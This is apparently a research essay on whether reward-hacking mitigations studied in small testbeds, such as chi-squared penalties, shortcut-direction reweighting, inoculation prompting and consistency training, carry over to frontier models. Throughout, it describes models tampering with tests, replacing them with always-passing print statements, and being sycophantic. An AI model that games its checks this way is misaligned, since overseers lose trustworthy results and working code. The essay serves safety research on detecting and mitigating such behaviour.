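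A low rate of hacking can also be misleading, as the same model shows. Training on the true reward reduced hacking from 40 to 3 per cent of attempts, but sustained hacking returned within 22 steps when the researchers restored the flawed reward. The model's answers to direct questions showed throughout that it still understood the exploits. Pre-onset checkpoints that hacked in under 5 per cent of attempts but understood the exploits well reached 37 per cent 20 steps later, while those that already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent but understood little reached only 25 per cent. A forecast based on behaviour alone, like SimHack's, could therefore predict onset much too late for a model that has learned an exploit and stopped using it.

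Absolute values have transferred only where researchers measured the target's starting behaviour and kept nearly everything else the same. No result so far justifies applying a testbed's limit of 20 nats or 164 steps to a frontier model. The engineers could instead train a small model from their own model family on their own coding tasks and use it to rank candidate recipes. They would still need a reliable way to recognise hacks in the small model's answers, which they may have for tampered tests but not for answers that merely sound convincing.

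## Do mitigation results transfer?

Ranking recipes by their onsets would help the engineers choose between training runs, but not decide whether to switch penalties. To decide that, they need to know how their model would respond to a change that nobody has yet made to it, which is the hardest kind of result to extrapolate. For the result to transfer, hacking has to arise in a similar way in the testbed and the frontier model, and the mitigation has to act on a stage that works similarly in both. In Bolker's terms, the testbed must be a surrogate. Even then, the mitigation may change the process it acts on, so that a comparison made beforehand no longer holds.

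### Interventions that change the system

Steel calls such interventions *structure-altering*. The irrigation project in the Malaysian village was one, because double-cropping broke up the relationships a forecast would have relied on. Trott distinguishes such cases from the more familiar ones in which planners are surprised because they misunderstood the system from the start.

Russo connects the idea to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that a statistical model can forecast well in the short term but fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions in response to the policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but a government that raised inflation on purpose couldn't count on lower unemployment.

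In a master's thesis on economic policy, den Ottolander explains the difficulty in terms of *modularity*. An intervention is modular if it changes only the part of the mechanism it targets. Training a neural network is rarely modular, since every part of the reward acts on the same weights. A penalty on visible hacking may therefore change what the policy learns as well as how often it hacks. Pan and colleagues' anomaly detectors don't raise this problem, because they only examine finished policies.

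Interventions that alter a system's structure can still have predictable effects. Before the US government auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, economists tested several sets of rules in the laboratory, and the rules the government chose worked as expected in the real sale. Predicting the auction was probably easier than predicting life in a village, because the government could impose the laboratory's rules on the bidders and so create much of the similarity that the prediction needed. Developers are in a comparable position when they can build a frontier model's training environment to match the one in which they tested a mitigation.

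They may also have tried a similar mitigation on an earlier model. Khosrowi accepts that past interventions on a target can be indirect evidence about a new intervention. But using them requires assumptions about whether the same mechanisms produce both effects and whether the new intervention is structure-altering. These assumptions are about as hard to support as those behind any other extrapolation.

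### The penalty and its theorem

The penalty that the engineers are considering comes with a mathematical guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ are the new policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. As before, $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. If $r = 0.8$, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and $\chi^2 = 1$, then the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the bound is $-0.25$, so the true reward may have fallen.

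The penalty follows from the theorem. Developers maximise the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. This penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty that language model developers commonly use.

It uses the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The policy that the KL penalty failed to prevent in the earlier calculation has a KL divergence of only about 0.02, but its $\chi^2$ divergence is about one million.

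The new penalty also compares *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy is in each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only actions, so it can miss small changes that add up, as they did in the glucose simulator. Nobody can calculate the divergence between occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's.

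### Results in simulators and a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. They also used a small grid world, in which a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. They ran a language model experiment too, in which a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

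| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

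In all five settings, both penalties prevented the collapse in true reward and the recommended one had the higher median, but the size of the effect varied considerably. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the recommended penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic simulator it achieved 11 per cent, far less than the other two results would have suggested.

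The language model result is weaker evidence for the new penalty than it looks. The difference between the two penalties was 0.13, about half the standard deviation among the KL runs. The experiment also couldn't test the change from actions to occupancy, because comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy when a model gives a single answer to each prompt. This change seems to account for most of the improvement in the simulators. When Laidlaw and colleagues replaced KL with $\chi^2$ but still compared only actions, the median rose slightly in the traffic simulator and fell slightly in the other three.

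Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter for language models once developers trained them over many turns or with tools. Frontier models now work this way, so the part of the penalty that had the most effect in the simulators may well be useful for them. But this experiment provides no direct evidence of that in a language model.

Choosing the penalty's strength is another obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to find the best value of $\lambda$ for each penalty, which the engineers couldn't do. The theorem gives a formula for $\lambda$, but it requires an estimate of $r$. The researchers tried values down to one-hundredth of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in the simulators and one ten-thousandth in the language model, which suggests that they didn't expect one setting to suit both.

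Carrying the penalty from one system to another is justified because each has a base policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated. If the penalty had failed in a simulator, the true reward would have ended below the base policy's. A failure could have been harder to see in the language model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation, so they didn't train on it directly. A policy that exploited a flaw common to both reward models would have looked like a success.

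### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about the total true reward, so it doesn't ensure that any particular hack becomes rarer. Suppose a starting model solves 40 per cent of coding problems honestly, passes another 20 per cent by tampering with the tests, and fails the rest. The proxy reward is 1 for every pass, and the true reward is 1 for every honest solution, so $r$ is about 0.67. Under the recommended penalty, at the strength the theorem suggests, the best policy passes every test, but one-third of its passes come from tampering, up from 20 per cent of all problems to about 33 per cent. The other two-thirds are honest.

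Both kinds of pass earn the same proxy reward, so the penalty preserves the original ratio of two genuine passes to each one obtained by tampering. True reward rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so this isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the model now tampers with a third of the tests, up from a fifth. Engineers who wanted to eliminate tampering would need a different mitigation or a better starting model.

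A severe penalty on rare behaviour also applies to rare successes. If the starting model solves a difficult problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 999 from the starting model, and is penalised as much as a policy that always uses an equally rare hack. This is a drawback for developers who use reinforcement learning to teach a model things it can hardly do yet.

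The guarantee also depends on the assumed correlation being right. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for wider classes of correlated proxies. It proposes training the policy to perform best under the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. This protects against more kinds of error in the proxy, but developers still have to decide how strong a correlation to assume.

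### A mitigation that acts on shortcuts

Coding testbeds are closer to what the engineers do. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. The models rewrote it from the start, but these attempts failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps, they went back to solving the problems legitimately. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests with print statements that always succeed, and this soon became their usual approach.

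The models returned to hacking because honest solutions received too little reward. When Wu and Tang gave them easier problems, Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, kept solving them honestly. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still returned to hacking. The curriculum that prevented hacking in one model failed in another of similar size in the same testbed. Its success depended on how difficult the problems were for each model.

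Wu and Tang's own mitigation uses the model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes a shortcut. In one pair, somebody either improves a score by closing customer complaints without resolving them, or fixes the underlying problem. The average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measure how far each answer's activity points in this direction and reduce the reward of answers that score above their group's average. They either subtract from the reward or scale it down.

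The table shows how often the trained models hacked on new problems when they still had access to the tests. The percentages in brackets are the share of the original hacking that remained.

| Model | No mitigation | Subtracting | Scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% (65%) | 24.9% (25%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% (61%) | 15.1% (19%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% (61%) | 18.1% (23%) |
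| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% (59%) | 16.0% (21%) |

These proportions are very similar. Wu and Tang chose the strength of the mitigation using Phi-4-mini and kept the same protocol for the other models, so this is a limited but real example of an effect size transferring. It fits the kind of rule Pearl suggests, in which a mitigation removes a fixed share of hacking however common the hacking is.

The rule did not hold when training offered no opportunity to hack. When Phi-4-mini was trained without access to the tests and later given access, it still tampered in 2.5 per cent of cases without the mitigation and 2.7 per cent with it. For Llama, the figures were 1.9 and 1.8 per cent. The mitigation reduces hacking that training would have reinforced, but it had no clear effect on the small tendency that remained without such reinforcement. It would therefore do little against a frontier model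 that exploits a flaw using knowledge it already had.

Wu and Tang state that they didn't design the testbed to represent production systems, and that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler. They wanted a hack they could recognise with certainty. Their result carried over from one model to the next because each showed the same internal sign when it hacked. This sign is a direction that hardly changed in Phi-4-mini and Llama after ordinary training, with or without access to the tests. They don't report the same comparison for models trained with the mitigation, where any effect on the models' internal structure would show up.

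In the testbed, the number of rewritten tests would have made a failure obvious. In a frontier model, the mitigation could fail because a hack doesn't involve the shortcut direction. Many of the wrong patches that Rajan found in training data looked like careless mistakes, and there is little reason to expect these to produce the same internal sign as deliberate tampering. Patches without that sign would keep their full reward, and the developers would see nothing unusual in the shortcut scores.

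All these runs also included a KL penalty, the type the engineers presumably use now, and Phi-4-mini still ended up hacking almost every time. The penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so this isn't evidence against stronger ones. But it does show that including a KL penalty isn't enough by itself to prevent hacking.

### Tying the hack to a prompt

Some mitigations are designed to alter structure. *Inoculation prompting*, for example, adds an explicit justification of the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, this changes what the model learns to associate with the behaviour, so that ordinary prompts no longer trigger it. Developers leave the justification out when they deploy the model.

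Khalifa and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic testbed with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both models exploited the loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time in training, but the hacking almost disappeared when the researchers removed the added instruction. They conclude that the behaviour was tied to the prompt and not deeply internalised.

The relevant measure of this mitigation is the hack rate after training, on prompts without the instruction. The hack rate during training would make it look like a complete failure. The later measurement carries over to real use only if real prompts resemble the test prompts. In the testbed, training and test prompts differed by one added instruction. People give a frontier model far more varied text, some of which might resemble the inoculation instruction by accident. If the mitigation failed in this way, the model would hack in rare bursts in response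 to particular wordings, and an average over test prompts could easily miss them.

### One treatment for four kinds of misbehaviour

Africa and Mani tested whether a treatment has the same effect on different unwanted behaviours in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). *Consistency training* encourages a model to give similar outputs when a prompt changes in irrelevant ways, or when the model answers several times. Developers like it because it needs few human-written answers. Africa and Mani applied seven versions of it to 108 model organisms, built from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

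Each organism had one of four problems. Some had learned from examples to hack rewards. Some showed *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. Others relied on spurious correlations, and the rest were sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic questions.

Two of the seven versions compare a plain prompt with one that contains a misleading cue. One version trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity on both.

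| Behaviour | Share of runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change, same activity | Average change, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

These two versions gave excellent results on reward hacking but did harm on sycophantic models, so someone who had tested them only on reward hacking might have recommended them too widely. Earlier researchers had reported the opposite for sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, so the training spread their bad answers. A sound answer to the plain prompt is a support factor for this training, in Cartwright's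 sense, much as a well-behaved base policy is for Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training weakens behaviours that vary a lot and strengthens those that are stable. Their sycophantic models followed one pattern of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models used many tricks. Reward-hacking answers differed between two model sizes about ten times as much as sycophantic answers did. If this explanation is right, the result may not apply to models that learn to hack through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often settles on a single exploit, as it did when Wu and Tang's models began using print statements, and consistency training could strengthen it.

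A control experiment raises another doubt about the good results. Africa and Mani trained some organisms on their own most likely answers, without selection or comparison. Reward hacking still fell in 70 per cent of runs, by 7.1 points on average. They attribute much of the improvement to a shift in the kind of text the models were trained on. The hacking may also have been a superficial effect of earlier fine-tuning, which almost any further training would have removed. A hack that a frontier model had learned over many thousands of steps might last longer.

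Scale may matter too. In exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training removed emergent misalignment entirely but increased reward hacking. This is weak evidence because there was only one run per setting, but a reversal at larger scale would matter for frontier models. Africa and Mani leave open whether artificially induced model organisms are good stand-ins for misaligned models in use.

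Consistency training also made the organisms more compliant with harmful requests, which measurements of the target behaviour would have missed. Their average compliance score on a benchmark of such requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A mitigation can therefore work as intended and still leave the model less safe.

### What makes a mitigation more likely to carry over

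A mitigation is easier to trust in a new system if its success depends on a condition that developers can check there beforehand, such as the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. However, a condition that is easy to measure may have little to do with the effect. Africa and Mani proved that choosing a model's highest-scoring answers increases misbehaviour if higher scores go with more of it, and reduces misbehaviour if they go with less. When they measured this relationship, it was mostly too weak to explain the large changes they saw.

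A mitigation is also more likely to transfer if its strength doesn't have to be tuned on the true reward. Wu and Tang's single setting worked on four models, which is more reassuring than if each model had needed its own. But the models all had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and faced the same exploit, and the reweighting formula can't produce a figure for an exploit that no testbed includes. A stronger test would apply one fixed setting to several exploits, including some that arose by accident.

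The mitigation should act on something the target's hacking depends on. Wu and Tang's method acts on the update, so it can't be expected to stop a hack that needs no update. Removing the opportunity, for instance by locking the test files, works whether the model learned the exploit in training or already knew it. It also requires the least extrapolation, because developers can check directly whether the files are locked. A more capable model might still find another way to get the same reward.

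Finally, the engineers should be able to detect failure before it does much damage. They could keep some coding tasks with reliable hidden tests out of training and use them to compare the two penalties on small models from the same family as the frontier model. They could then train the frontier model with the better penalty for a short period and check its results on the hidden tests. This is partly an experiment on the target, so the conclusion would no longer depend only on the small models. If the penalty failed on such tasks early in training, the engineers would find out while they could still go back to an earlier version of the model, but they would miss a failure that appeared only later or only on work that no hidden test can score.
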